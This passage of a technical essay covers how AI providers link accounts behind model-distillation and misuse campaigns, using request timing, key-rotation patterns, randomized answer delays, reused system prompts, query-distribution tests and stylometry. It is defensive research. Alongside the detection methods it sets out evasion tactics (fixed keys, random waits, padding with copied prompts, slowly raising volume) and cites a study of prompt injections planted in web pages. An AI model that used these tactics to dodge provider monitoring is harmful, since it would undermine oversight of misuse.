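Unrelated customers also tend to be active at the same times. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of Chutes, a platform that runs language models for its customers. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and evening (UTC), especially on weekdays, and fell overnight and at weekends.

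Suppose two strangers in one time zone each send one request a day, at a random time within the same eight working hours. Their requests will fall in the same hour one day in eight. A provider that treats all hours as equally likely expects a match one day in 24, so it gives each match 1.6 bits too much weight. Twenty matches would add about 32 bits of false evidence that one actor controls both accounts, more than the 28.6 bits against common control that each pair starts with in a search through all pairs.

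Unrelated accounts can act at the same time for innocent reasons, so investigators need a baseline that shows how often to expect this. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) describes one that keeps the date of each action but replaces its hour with one drawn at random from the account's usual hours on that day of the week. Two unrelated accounts in the same time zone then act at the same time about as often in the simulated data as in the real data, so their shared hours no longer count as evidence of a link.

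This does not deal with a product launch, when many customers become active at unusual hours. For such surges, the same paper has a baseline that redraws an account's times from those of everyone who acted on the same item, such as a social-media post. An AI provider could treat a new model as the item, and customers who all tried it on launch day would no longer look coordinated. But a campaign that made most of the requests to a model would largely be compared with itself.

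Many users of one popular model on Chutes became active within the same part of a month. Nixon and colleagues suggest that related accounts may have been spreading traffic to stay under the platform's limits, but the published trace has no prompts or names that could confirm this.

A simpler baseline slides one account's whole timeline against the other's and counts the coincidences again. This preserves each account's own rhythm but breaks any link between their exact times of activity. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) proves that this method can control the rate of false detections under mild assumptions. The size of the shift matters because two unrelated people may coincide often merely by working the same hours. A shift of whole days preserves that overlap, but a shift of five hours reduces it, which makes their actual coincidences look suspicious.

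Real traffic can also violate the assumptions. Khilar applied random shifts to 1.96 million chatbot requests, and control groups crossed a strict significance threshold 2.3 times as often as they should have. The start times were estimates, which may explain part of the excess. Khilar recommends setting thresholds from real past traffic instead.

### Why accounts take turns

The operator of a distillation campaign has a queue of work to spread over many accounts and usually has no reason to send the same request from all of them at once, so some accounts will be idle while others are busy. Research on social networks has begun to consider this pattern too. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) simulates groups in which some accounts stay silent while others act.

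Khilar's paper of November 2026 studies the pattern in API traffic, using only when each request arrives and when its answer finishes. In a typical client, each worker process sends a request, waits for the whole answer, then sends the next. Code called the dispatcher chooses the key for each request. If eight workers share 40 keys, at most eight keys are busy at any moment, and when one becomes idle, another soon becomes busy.

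The occupancy ratio *R* measures this. Let *X*ᵢ be the number of requests in progress on key *i*, and *N* the total for all keys in the pool. Then

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ).

For independent keys, the variances add up, so *R* is 1. When keys take turns, a rise on one tends to offset a fall on another, so the total is steadier and *R* drops below 1. If keys are busy at the same times, *R* rises above 1, so the ratio also detects keys acting in lockstep.

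For *K* workers that are each busy a fraction *p* of the time and choose at random among *M* keys,

*R* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*).

With eight workers busy 80 per cent of the time, the total averages 6.4 requests and has a variance of 1.28. The variances of the 40 separate keys add up to about 6.27, so the ratio of the two, *R*, is about 0.2.

Shared working hours would raise *R*, so Khilar also computes it after dividing time into short blocks, such as 20 seconds, and subtracting each key's average within the block. This removes daily rhythms and most of the effect of a launch. It doesn't remove the effect of an overloaded server, which slows all responses at once and can make independent keys appear to act together. In one test, this effect gave a steady stream of requests on random keys an *R* of 1.18. When Khilar counted only the arrivals of requests, *R* fell to 0.98. Server load can't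 create false evidence of turn-taking, because it only raises *R*.

### Rings, hand-offs and the number of workers

Many dispatchers use round-robin order, sending requests to each key in turn and then starting again at the first. Suppose a pool of 40 keys sends two requests a second and each answer takes three seconds. Each key gets a request every 20 seconds, and at any moment about six consecutive keys in the operator's list are busy. This busy group moves steadily around the list, which Khilar calls a ring.

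The correlation between two keys therefore depends on how far apart they are in the list. If a key is busy a fraction *p* of the time, and two keys *d* places apart are both busy a fraction *o* of the time, their correlation is

*c*(*d*) = (*o* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, *p* is 3/20, or 0.15. Neighbouring keys start half a second apart and overlap for 2.5 of every 20 seconds, which gives a correlation of 0.80. The correlation falls to 0.41 for keys three places apart, and to −0.18 for keys six or more places apart, because those are never busy together. Khilar calculated such curves from the measured answer times and delays, without fitting any parameters, and the typical error in live tests was 0.02 or less.

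A provider can also infer the order of the operator's key list from the correlations. The order shows which keys are probably in the same configuration file and may show where the campaign will move after a ban. Round-robin order also gives every key the same number of requests, to within one, whereas random choice makes the counts vary much more.

A hand-off occurs when an answer ends on one key and a request starts on another a moment later, often because the same worker has switched keys. If each worker goes through the list of keys separately, key 8 will nearly always follow key 7. If all workers take their next key from one shared counter, other workers take keys while one waits for its answer. With eight workers, each worker's next key is then on average eight places further down the list.

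The provider can estimate how many workers are behind a pool using Little's law, a result in queueing theory. The number of workers equals the request rate multiplied by the time each worker takes to complete a cycle. If a pool sends two requests a second, and each cycle consists of a three-second answer and a one-second pause, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers. The provider can't observe the pause directly, but can estimate it from the extra requests that start shortly after each answer ends.

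Khilar's estimates were within 0.4 of the true number of workers for ten test pools whose workers were constantly busy. They were less accurate for less regular clients. For example, a pool of six workers that sent every request on two keys and kept the faster answer was estimated to have about nine. The estimates are also of processes, not people, and one person can easily run hundreds of workers.

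### Finding the rest of a pool

Timing is most useful when a provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts, which serve as a seed. Khilar scores every other key in three ways: whether it is busy when the seed is idle, whether hand-offs connect it to the seed, and whether it is busy at the same moments as the seed. The method chooses among these scores by hiding each seed key in turn and checking which score best recovers it, so it needs no labels beyond the seed.

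The main live test used 742 keys, simulated users and a small language model on a single graphics processor. Khilar used a fifth of each pool as the seed and ranked all the other keys. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random key from the pool ranks above a random unrelated key. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| How the client chooses a key | AUC after 20 minutes |
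|---|---|
| At random, in a legitimate company's pool | 1.00 |
| Two keys per request, keeping the first answer | 0.98 |
| By a fixed rule based on the task | 0.94 |
| At random, in a campaign's pool | 0.92–0.95 |
| Same key until the provider refuses a request | 0.79–0.81 |
| Round-robin from a shared counter | 0.72 |
| Same key for up to 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |

*How well timing ranked the rest of each pool from a 20 per cent seed. Ranges cover two ways of dividing the load between servers.*

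Timing correlation works poorly on round-robin pools because a key correlates strongly only with its neighbours in the list, and a small seed contains few of those. In an earlier test, the AUC was 0.5 for AI agents that kept one key for a whole task, so the seed did not help.

Khilar then used three separate hours of the Chutes trace, which had 3,014, 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. The trace contains no known campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated pools with realistic answer times. Detection again worked well for the four kinds of pool at the top of the table, with AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. In every hour, the software also identified the dispatcher for 10 of the 11 pools and flagged at most 4 per cent of random groups of real accounts.

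These are good results, but even a high AUC can leave many false matches in a large population. With an AUC of 0.95, on average 5 per cent of unrelated keys rank above a campaign key. That is about 35 keys in a test with 700 unrelated ones, but 50,000 among a million. A large provider would have to narrow the candidates first, perhaps to accounts that use the same model heavily, or combine timing with other signals. Unlike most of those signals, timing can find accounts that an operator bought separately and that share no card, phone number or address with the seed.

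### Searching without a seed

The Chutes trace also contained real accounts that appeared to share a dispatcher. Khilar found 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in one hour, nearly all to the same model. If the requests had been assigned at random, the chance of counts this close together would have been about 1 in 10³⁰. The timing independently showed a ring, and the software classified the group as a round-robin relay. The planned search missed a second group of 56 accounts with the same pattern, which Khilar found only in a later search of the busiest accounts.

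Nobody outside Chutes can tell who ran these groups, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate there. Another group looks innocent. Its 16 accounts sent exactly 273 requests each, at the same moments, and each account used a different model. Someone was probably comparing models on the same prompts.

The search did not find the simulated ring that Khilar had planted among all the accounts in any of the three hours. When there are many accounts, chance correlations add up and can hide a weak ring. The time needed to detect a ring is proportional to the number of accounts and inversely proportional to the square of the ring's strength. Khilar had estimated the constant in this formula from simulations, but detection in real traffic takes about 2.8 times as long. With the corrected constant, the formula gives 59 minutes for finding the 46-account relay among 3,014 accounts. Finding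 an equally strong ring among 100,000 accounts would take about 33 hours. Content classifiers often ban accounts within two hours, so a blind search is useful mainly for campaigns that they miss.

Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before running the experiments, and 52 held. This makes the successes more credible, since Khilar could otherwise have reported only the tests that worked. But Khilar also designed the simulated campaigns, and no test used a real campaign with a known operator.

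### Testing a link with random delays

Besides observing timing, the provider can run an experiment on accounts it already suspects. For each request, it secretly chooses at random, with even odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by, say, 150 milliseconds. If the worker that receives a delayed answer sends its next request through another key, that request will also arrive late. If the two keys are unrelated, the delay can't affect when requests arrive on the second key.

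The test statistic is the difference between the average time until the next requests on other keys after heads and the same average after tails. Unrelated requests make this difference smaller. If half of the requests in the measurement window come from the worker that received the answer, a delay of 150 milliseconds produces an average difference of about 75 milliseconds. With one unrelated request a second and a one-second window, Khilar's formula implies that about 475 answers would be enough for a difference of four standard errors.

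To find out whether chance could explain the result, the provider randomly reassigns the heads and tails *B* times, without changing the traffic data, and recalculates the difference each time. If *b* of the reassignments give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

(*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

With 1,999 reassignments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The p-value is exact because the provider tossed the coins itself and knows the probability of each assignment. It is not the probability that the keys are unrelated. A provider that tested 2,000 unrelated pools should expect about one of them to reach 0.0005, so it has to require stronger evidence as it runs more tests.

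In two live runs, Khilar split each pool in half and checked whether delays on one half affected requests on the other. Four pools, including the legitimate company's, reached the minimum p-value in both runs. None of the 50 groups of simulated ordinary users had a p-value below 0.01 in either run.

The delay adds only about 76 milliseconds per answer on average for honest customers. However, an operator's software could easily detect the pause before the end of an answer. Spreading the delay over the whole answer made it almost undetectable in any single request, and the test still worked on clients that changed keys with every request. It failed when clients added random waits of up to two seconds. Such waits reduce each worker's throughput by about a quarter, which an operator can make up for by running more workers.

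### When timing cannot help

If each worker always uses the same key, there are no hand-offs to detect, and the traffic looks exactly like that of several unrelated customers who each run one program. Khilar proves that no timing test can do better than chance in this case, so a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of such customers will catch at most 1 per cent of such campaigns. The same is true of a relay that chooses keys at random and sends requests at a steady rate.

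The throughput an operator loses by fixing the keys depends on the provider's limits. Khilar compared fixed keys with a round-robin pool of 40 keys. With eight workers and a limit of 15 requests a minute per key, fixed keys lost almost no throughput. With a limit of three a minute, they kept only 55 to 61 per cent of it, because eight workers with one key each can send at most 24 requests a minute, while the round-robin pool can use the allowances of all 40 keys. With 40 workers, fixed keys kept 83 to 87 per cent.

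Real limits may be far looser than this. A worker that waits seven or eight seconds for each answer can send about eight requests a minute, and Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows at least 1,000. So request limits alone would hardly slow an operator who uses fixed keys, though token limits might. Fixed keys have another disadvantage for an operator with few workers, because each account sends more of the campaign's prompts and is easier for a content monitor to flag.

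Random waits are less effective at hiding a round-robin pool once the provider has singled it out for testing. Khilar's software still detected the pattern with waits of up to 30 seconds, which roughly halved the throughput of eight workers. But waits of only two seconds reduced the AUC for finding the rest of a pool from at least 0.91 to 0.69. Finding the rest of a pool is the method's most useful application and the easiest to disrupt, so the method will work best against operators who use standard tools unmodified.

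Timing can also cause false alarms, because it works just as well on honest customers. The legitimate company's pool was the easiest to reconstruct. A provider already knows which keys belong to one organisation, so false alarms are mainly a problem when honest customers share a dispatcher across separate accounts, as resellers and some teams do. If such pools were ten times as common as campaigns and equally easy to detect, only one in 11 alarms from a blind search would point to a campaign. Each of the three hours of Chutes traffic contained one rotating group among a few thousand active accounts, but Khilar could not determine whether any of these groups was a campaign.

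## Reused system prompts, scaffolds and target lists

Accounts that are active at different times may still be doing the same work. An operator with many accounts is unlikely to write a separate program for each, so the same instructions, tools and target lists tend to appear in many of the accounts. Changing the payment card or using a residential proxy doesn't alter this text, and the provider can compare it across accounts wherever it can see the prompts.

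The most useful text for linking accounts is often the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer's program sends before the user's messages. Many programs also send tool definitions, which describe the functions the model may call, such as a database search. Both usually change much less between requests than the user's messages. Reused text is a different signal from writing habits, which may persist even when an operator rewrites every prompt.

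### Exact and approximate matches

The method that takes the least computation is to normalise each prompt and hash it. Normalising removes differences that don't matter, for example by lowercasing the text, collapsing repeated spaces and replacing dates and customer names with placeholders. The provider then looks up the hash in an index, so it doesn't have to compare pairs of accounts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a cruder version on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, grouping prompts by their first 100 characters and ignoring whitespace. WildChat contains large families of near-identical prompts from automated programs, such as image-generation and data-labelling bots.

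Changing one word gives a completely different hash. To catch near-duplicates, the provider can cut each prompt into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, three words. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Take the prompt "You are a careful tax clerk who checks every invoice twice", and a second version with "patient" in place of "careful". Each has 11 words and therefore nine shingles. The changed word affects three of them, which leaves six in common, so the similarity is

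6 / (9 + 9 − 6) = 0.5.

In a 500-word prompt, the same change would leave a similarity of 0.99, so small edits lower the score much less for long prompts than for short ones. Two long prompts can still have a low score if each account adds its own material. For example, two 600-word prompts that share only a 300-word template have a similarity of 0.33. If the provider already knows the template, it can instead measure what share of the template's shingles appear in each prompt, which here is 100 per cent.

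Computing exact similarities for large collections takes a lot of processing, as *LSHBloom* (2024) explains. The usual shortcut is MinHash, which Andrei Broder invented in 1997. According to *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), the search engine AltaVista first used it to remove duplicate web pages from its results. A hash function assigns each shingle a random-looking number, and the provider keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. In the example, each of the 12 distinct shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two prompts get the same minimum if that shingle is one of the six they share, so the probability of a match is 6/12, which equals their Jaccard similarity. With 64 hash functions, the share of matching minimums estimates the similarity with a standard error of about 0.06.

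MinHash also provides a form of blocking. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which removed near-duplicates from about 1.08 million Somali web documents, split the 64 numbers into 16 bands of four and compared only documents that agreed on at least one whole band. The probability of comparing two documents with similarity *J* is

1 − (1 − *J*⁴)¹⁶.

The chance that a pair passes the first filter is above 99.9 per cent at a similarity of 0.8, 64 per cent at 0.5 and 2.5 per cent at 0.2. The project then computed the exact similarity of the pairs that passed and accepted those at 0.8 or above.

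A thorough paraphrase may share no shingles with the original. A provider can look for such paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But it is hard to choose how similar two embeddings must be to count as a match. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that only 35 per cent of rephrased maths problems fell within the distance the study used for near-duplicates. A looser threshold would catch more of them, but it would also match prompts from unrelated customers with the same task, such as two airlines that each run a customer-service bot.

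### How widely the text circulates

Two people don't write the same 300 words by coincidence, so a long exact match shows that the texts have a common source. How strongly the match links two accounts depends on how many customers had access to that source. If 20,000 of a million accounts use a public template, and half of all pairs of accounts run by the same operator share it, the rare-value formula gives a match only 4.6 bits of evidence. A tool definition found on 20 accounts, with the same rate of sharing, would add 14.6 bits. That is probably an underestimate, since some of the 20 accounts may be the operator's own.

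| Shared item | Strength as evidence | How unrelated accounts might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompt template or scaffold | Very weak | Anyone can download it |
| Default tool definitions | Weak | Same plugin or framework |
| Narrow task | Weak to moderate | Same profession, course or benchmark |
| Unusual error | Strong if public copies lack it | Copied along with the text |
| Private tool definition | Strong | Contractors, former staff, leaks |
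| Internal project name | Strong, and may identify the organisation | Partners, or a name that is not so unusual |
| Long list of obscure victims | Strong | Same published or purchased list |

*Approximate ranking of reused material, from the most common to the rarest.*

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studied instructions placed in web pages to manipulate AI models. It grouped about 15,300 of them into 363 templates by word overlap, and the most common template appeared on 2,722 pages. One author might control all those pages, or thousands of people might have copied the template, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

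*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined AI chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. The plugins come with default tool instructions, so unrelated shops may send the same instructions. Four plugins also exposed the site owner's own system prompt in plain text, where any visitor could copy it.

Investigators should treat lists of victims with the same caution. Suppose two attackers each choose ten targets at random from 10,000 vulnerable organisations. The chance that they share three or more is about one in 12 million. If both choose from the same published list of 50, the chance rises to 31 per cent. Before counting the overlap as evidence, an investigator should check whether the victims all appear on such a list, or all run a product with a newly announced flaw.

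### Shared work in published cases

Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe several groups of accounts that shared tasks, scripts or targets. The reports give much more detail about what the accounts did than about how investigators linked them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one of the clearest links. An operation that OpenAI named "Trolling Stone" used ChatGPT accounts that very likely operated from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with further activity probably from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English and the others mainly in Russian, but they all generated Argentinian Spanish text about the arrest of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. The topic is unusual for people in those countries, but unrelated users can also be interested in the same news story.

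The operating instructions are much stronger evidence. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out orders that included posting 20 times a day from each fake account. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. OpenAI also matched the accounts' output to posts on the operation's Facebook pages and in comment sections. It does not say how many accounts it banned, which one it found first, or whether they shared any payment or network details. It connects the Pakistani activity to a for-hire actor, so more than one organisation may have run the accounts as part of a single campaign.

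The same report describes a small set of accounts that drafted emails from supposed employees of "Nimbus Hub Consulting", a company ostensibly based in Hong Kong. This resembles a match on an internal project name, because few strangers would have a reason to write on the firm's behalf. The users also wrote in Simplified Chinese, which is more typical of mainland China, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI again does not say how many accounts there were or whether it used the company name to find further accounts.

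OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a cluster of accounts that produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs. A social-media account that posted one of these cartoons had also posted images from an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI called this overlap insufficient to establish a connection between the two operations, which seems right, since anyone can repost an image.

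A shared target can be equally inconclusive. A user whom OpenAI associated with Chinese law enforcement in February targeted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and so did a separate cluster in June. OpenAI thought the June cluster's operators probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. It noted the similarity but did not attribute the two to one actor. Li is a prominent critic of the Chinese government, so several organisations could easily have targeted him.

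Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a cyber operation in which Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations through several parallel workstreams. The workstreams shared tools and infrastructure, and the operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that later sessions could continue the work. If two accounts loaded the same private file of this kind, that would be very strong evidence that one actor controlled both. Anthropic does not say whether this happened or how many accounts the group had.

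Two other actors in the same report, a Russian-speaking extortionist and a French-speaking hacktivist, used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, but Anthropic found no connection between the two. It grouped the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates despite their different tools and did not explain how it ruled out imitators.

Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts and added the same distinctive instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Khilar writes that Anthropic linked the accounts through this prompt. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports only that the campaign used the prompt.

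### Testing a window of traffic

A provider can also look for a campaign without knowing any of its text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a window of recent queries with ordinary traffic from the past. They compute an embedding for every query, then measure how far apart the two collections are with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

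MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

If those averages are 0.34, 0.30 and 0.29, the result is 0.06. Two samples of the same traffic would give a value near zero. The provider sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results from comparing many pairs of ordinary samples, so it needs no examples of attacks.

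Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and normal queries, with 1,500 queries in each window. The test raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of ordinary windows. It detected 59 per cent of windows in which 5 per cent of queries came from an attacker, 93.7 per cent at an attacker share of 10 per cent, and all of them at 25 per cent or more. Large windows are essential, because in five of the combinations, reducing the window to 100 queries cut detection at a 5 per cent share from 74.4 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

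An alarm does not identify the accounts responsible. The test is more useful for linking if the provider already suspects a group of accounts and can pool their queries. Ten accounts with 150 queries each would fill one window, even if none had sent enough to stand out alone. An alarm would then show that the group's queries are unusual as a whole, but not that the accounts have one owner.

The past traffic used as a reference must also be free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues put attack queries into 5 per cent of the reference data, the false alarm rate on ordinary windows rose from 1.1 to 62.7 per cent. Week-to-week changes in real traffic also cause false alarms. In Khilar's tests on whole weeks of WildChat, the method raised an alarm in 11.6 per cent of weeks without a campaign, although the threshold was meant to allow 1 per cent.

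### Groups of accounts that move together

Khilar's own method is meant to identify the accounts from their queries alone, when payment, network and device data have failed to link them. The study used WildChat and treated each scrambled IP address as an account. Khilar added campaigns of 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, with each account as active as a typical real one.

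The method represents each account by the topics of its queries and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. Typical queries leave an account near zero, while repeated requests for maths problems move it away from zero in a "maths" direction. The method then looks for a group of accounts that have moved in the same direction, scores that group, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all scores from past weeks.

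The first version gave more weight to accounts that had moved further, which made it easy to defeat with padding. If half of a campaign account's queries are copies of ordinary users' prompts, its movement towards maths shrinks from, say, 10 units to 5. A student who asks only about chemistry may then stand out more. Padding hardly changes the direction, however, so a later version, called hollowed selection, compares only directions. For two different accounts *a* and *b*, it computes

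*R*ₐᵦ = (*y*ₐ · *y*ᵦ) / (‖*y*ₐ‖ ‖*y*ᵦ‖),

where *y* is an account's movement after subtracting the average for that week. The result is 1 for two accounts that moved in exactly the same direction, however far each of them went, and 0 for two that moved in unrelated directions. Comparisons of an account with itself count as zero, so a single eccentric user can't dominate the search.

Khilar developed the method on one set of weeks, froze it, and then ran it once on 17 later weeks.

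| Accounts added to the week | First version | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign with prompts from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Same campaign, half padding | 0% | 57% |
| Campaign built from real users' prompts, with extra maths | 0% | 4% |
| Legitimate benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Legitimate benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% |
| None | 1.8% | 1.9% |

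*How often each version raised an alarm in the held-out weeks, with 64 to 252 accounts a week.*

In the final test, the method caught unpadded campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, depending on the version and setting. Hollowed selection caught padded campaigns in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks, and did best when it was given each week's whole population. Monitors that checked one account at a time had caught almost none in the development weeks.

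These are strong results for a method that uses no metadata, but an alarm exposes only part of a campaign. Nearly every account flagged by the first version, the prompt-based test that Khilar's timing paper cites, belonged to the campaign. Those accounts made up only 12 to 31 per cent of it, or about 6 to 15 out of 50, so a reviewer could reliably start from them but would still have to find the rest.

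Padding also makes a campaign less useful to the operator, because the extra queries teach the student model little. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 answers from each campaign. Its score on a test of school maths rose by 10.4 percentage points without padding and by 7.6 when half the campaign was padding. Campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42 per cent of the full gain. These figures come from one small model and one test, and the best covert campaign's gain was about 18 problems out of 400. Another model, which already had most of the skill, learned just as much from padded campaigns, so some operators may lose little by evading detection.

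### The benign-coordination barrier

The benchmark runs in the table are false alarms that are especially hard to eliminate, because a company that tests a model on a standard set of maths problems from several accounts behaves much like a distillation campaign. In the development weeks, such runs triggered the first version 79 to 80 per cent of the time, about as often as distillation did. Khilar concludes that the method detects a coordinated shift in topic, whatever the reason for it.

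Ordinary customers' accounts often look coordinated, because students have the same homework and companies run one script from several accounts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that many WildChat prompts use identical templates for tasks such as translation and picking out names in a text. A weekly search for the most coordinated group will therefore always find one, even when there is no campaign.

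Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. It depends on the score of each week's most distinctive innocent group. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the barrier is the score that this group stays below in 99 per cent of weeks. If the barrier is 3.2, a campaign triggers an alarm at 3.5 but not at 3.0. Because the barrier depends entirely on the provider's honest customers, the same campaign might be easy to detect on one service and undetectable on another.

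A better algorithm can't remove the problem when innocent groups behave exactly like the campaign. If such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the test may raise false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, the test can detect the campaign at most α/π of the time. For example, if the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and a class or company that behaves like the campaign appears in one week out of ten, the limit is 10 per cent. The proof covers only tests based on the queries alone, so other evidence, such as a shared payment card, could still distinguish the campaign from an innocent group.

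The barrier also changes over time. Khilar divided the strength of the strongest common direction in real weeks by its strength after shuffling queries among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, so users were barely more coordinated than chance, but 2.22 in the later weeks. A provider would have to keep measuring this on its own traffic, and a patient operator could interfere with the measurement. When Khilar gradually increased a campaign's volume over the eight weeks used to set the threshold, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent, because the campaign had become part of the software's baseline for normal traffic.

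Campaigns are even harder to detect in large populations. They made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in the main tests, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05 per cent. At shares of 2.5 per cent or below, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught most campaigns. Even at a share of 0.5 per cent, the campaign's 50 accounts would have scored above the threshold if the software had chosen the right group, but its search ranked innocent groups higher.

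Known accounts make that search much easier. Khilar gave the software 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 others whose directions matched them best. This recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The test assumed that the size of the campaign was known and used idealised thresholds, which a provider could not set in practice. Even with these advantages, if all 50 additions were new, at least 15 of them belonged to somebody else, because a campaign with 15 known accounts had only 35 left to find.

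## Prompt stylometry

Stylometry infers who wrote a text from writing habits, such as misspelling the same word, putting commas in the same odd places and phrasing instructions the same way. These habits may remain even when an operator rewrites every prompt so that no text matches across accounts.

Most stylometry research concerns attribution, which means picking the author of an anonymous text from a list. In *Authorship Attribution*, Koppel, Schler and Argamon describe the simplest case as a small, closed list with plenty of text by each candidate. Verification means deciding only whether two texts have the same author. Account linkage needs verification because a new account may belong to someone the provider has never seen, and a method that must choose from a list will then name the wrong person. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Writing Style Drifts* that verification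 also works on new authors without retraining.

### Features and author embeddings

Most stylistic features are weak individually. A preference for "since" over "because", for example, typically carries less than one bit of information, according to Arvind Narayanan's blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). Stylometry often uses function words like these because people need them whatever the subject. Short character sequences capture word endings, abbreviations and habitual spelling errors without anyone having to list them in advance.

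Punctuation reveals most about an author where its rules are loose. Japanese has no strict rule for placing commas, so *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge et al., 2026) counted which character followed each comma. The choice of language can reveal even more, for example if an operator writes English instructions with Chinese comments. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils et al., 2026) excluded non-English conversations from its coding data because so few users wrote them that the language alone would identify the author.

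Users have habits in how they write prompts. One starts by assigning the model a role, another numbers every instruction, and a third always ends by forbidding explanations. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) calls a user's consistent choices of words, syntax and interaction style a "prompt idiolect".

A neural network can also learn the features itself. To produce author embeddings, developers train the network to give similar numbers to texts by one person, even when the texts cover different subjects. This training distinguishes author embeddings from those used to find paraphrases.

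Kiefer and colleagues compared three methods on German texts from a fan-fiction site: a classifier with more than 4,000 hand-made features, an author embedding, and a large language model trained to judge pairs of texts. The language model did best, with F1 scores of 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. Its lead disappeared when they made every text 500 words long and trained on fewer pairs.

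### From a similarity score to a match weight

Two texts may have an embedding similarity of 0.8 merely because both are typical office English, so the score is not the probability that one person wrote both. The likelihood ratio accounts for this. It is the probability of the observed similarity if one person wrote both texts, divided by its probability if different people did. Its base-2 logarithm is called a match weight.

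Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain the usual conversion, called calibration. The analyst scores many pairs of texts whose authors are known, then uses logistic regression to fit a line,

log LR = *α* + *βx*,

where *x* is the similarity score. If *α* is −6 bits and *β* is 10, a score of 0.9 gives 3 bits in favour of a common author, 0.6 gives none, and 0.4 gives 2 bits against.

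The calibration pairs must resemble the texts in question, which for a provider means prompts from API accounts with known owners. Barlow and colleagues devised a correction that needs reference texts but no calibration pairs. It outperformed logistic regression in about 45 per cent of their tests, so it may be a reasonable substitute where labelled pairs are scarce.

Forensic linguists assess calibrated ratios with an error score that is 1 for a useless system and approaches 0 for a perfect one. Ghatpande and colleagues combined five sets of stylistic features with two embeddings and achieved a score of 0.32 on blog excerpts by 2,287 authors. Each excerpt had about 1,000 characters, roughly ten times the length of the median prompt in *PromptPrint*.

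Kiefer and colleagues' scores can be converted roughly into bits. Half of their pairs shared an author, so an F1 of 0.89 means about 89 per cent of the verdicts were right. If the errors were split evenly between false matches and missed matches, a verdict of "same author" provides log₂(0.89/0.11), or about 3 bits, of evidence. That is about as much as the common client fingerprint in the earlier worked example, and far less than the card's 21.5 bits. For reviews written nine to ten years apart, F1 fell to 0.69, which reduces the evidence to 1.2 bits.

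### From blogs to chat logs

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) ran the first test at the scale of the internet, reported in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. They removed three posts from a blog, reduced them to about 1,200 features chosen to avoid capturing the topic, and ranked 100,000 blogs as possible sources. The correct blog ranked first in 20 per cent of cases and in the top 20 in 35 per cent. They also tried to match about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same author, which was harder because the context often differed.

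Language models have since made it practical to link accounts by what posts reveal about their writers' lives and interests. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise these details for each person, then used embeddings to find similar summaries. A model chose among the closest, and the system abstained when confidence was low. To test it, they took people who had linked their LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, removed names and links, and tried to match the profiles to the accounts. They also split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves.

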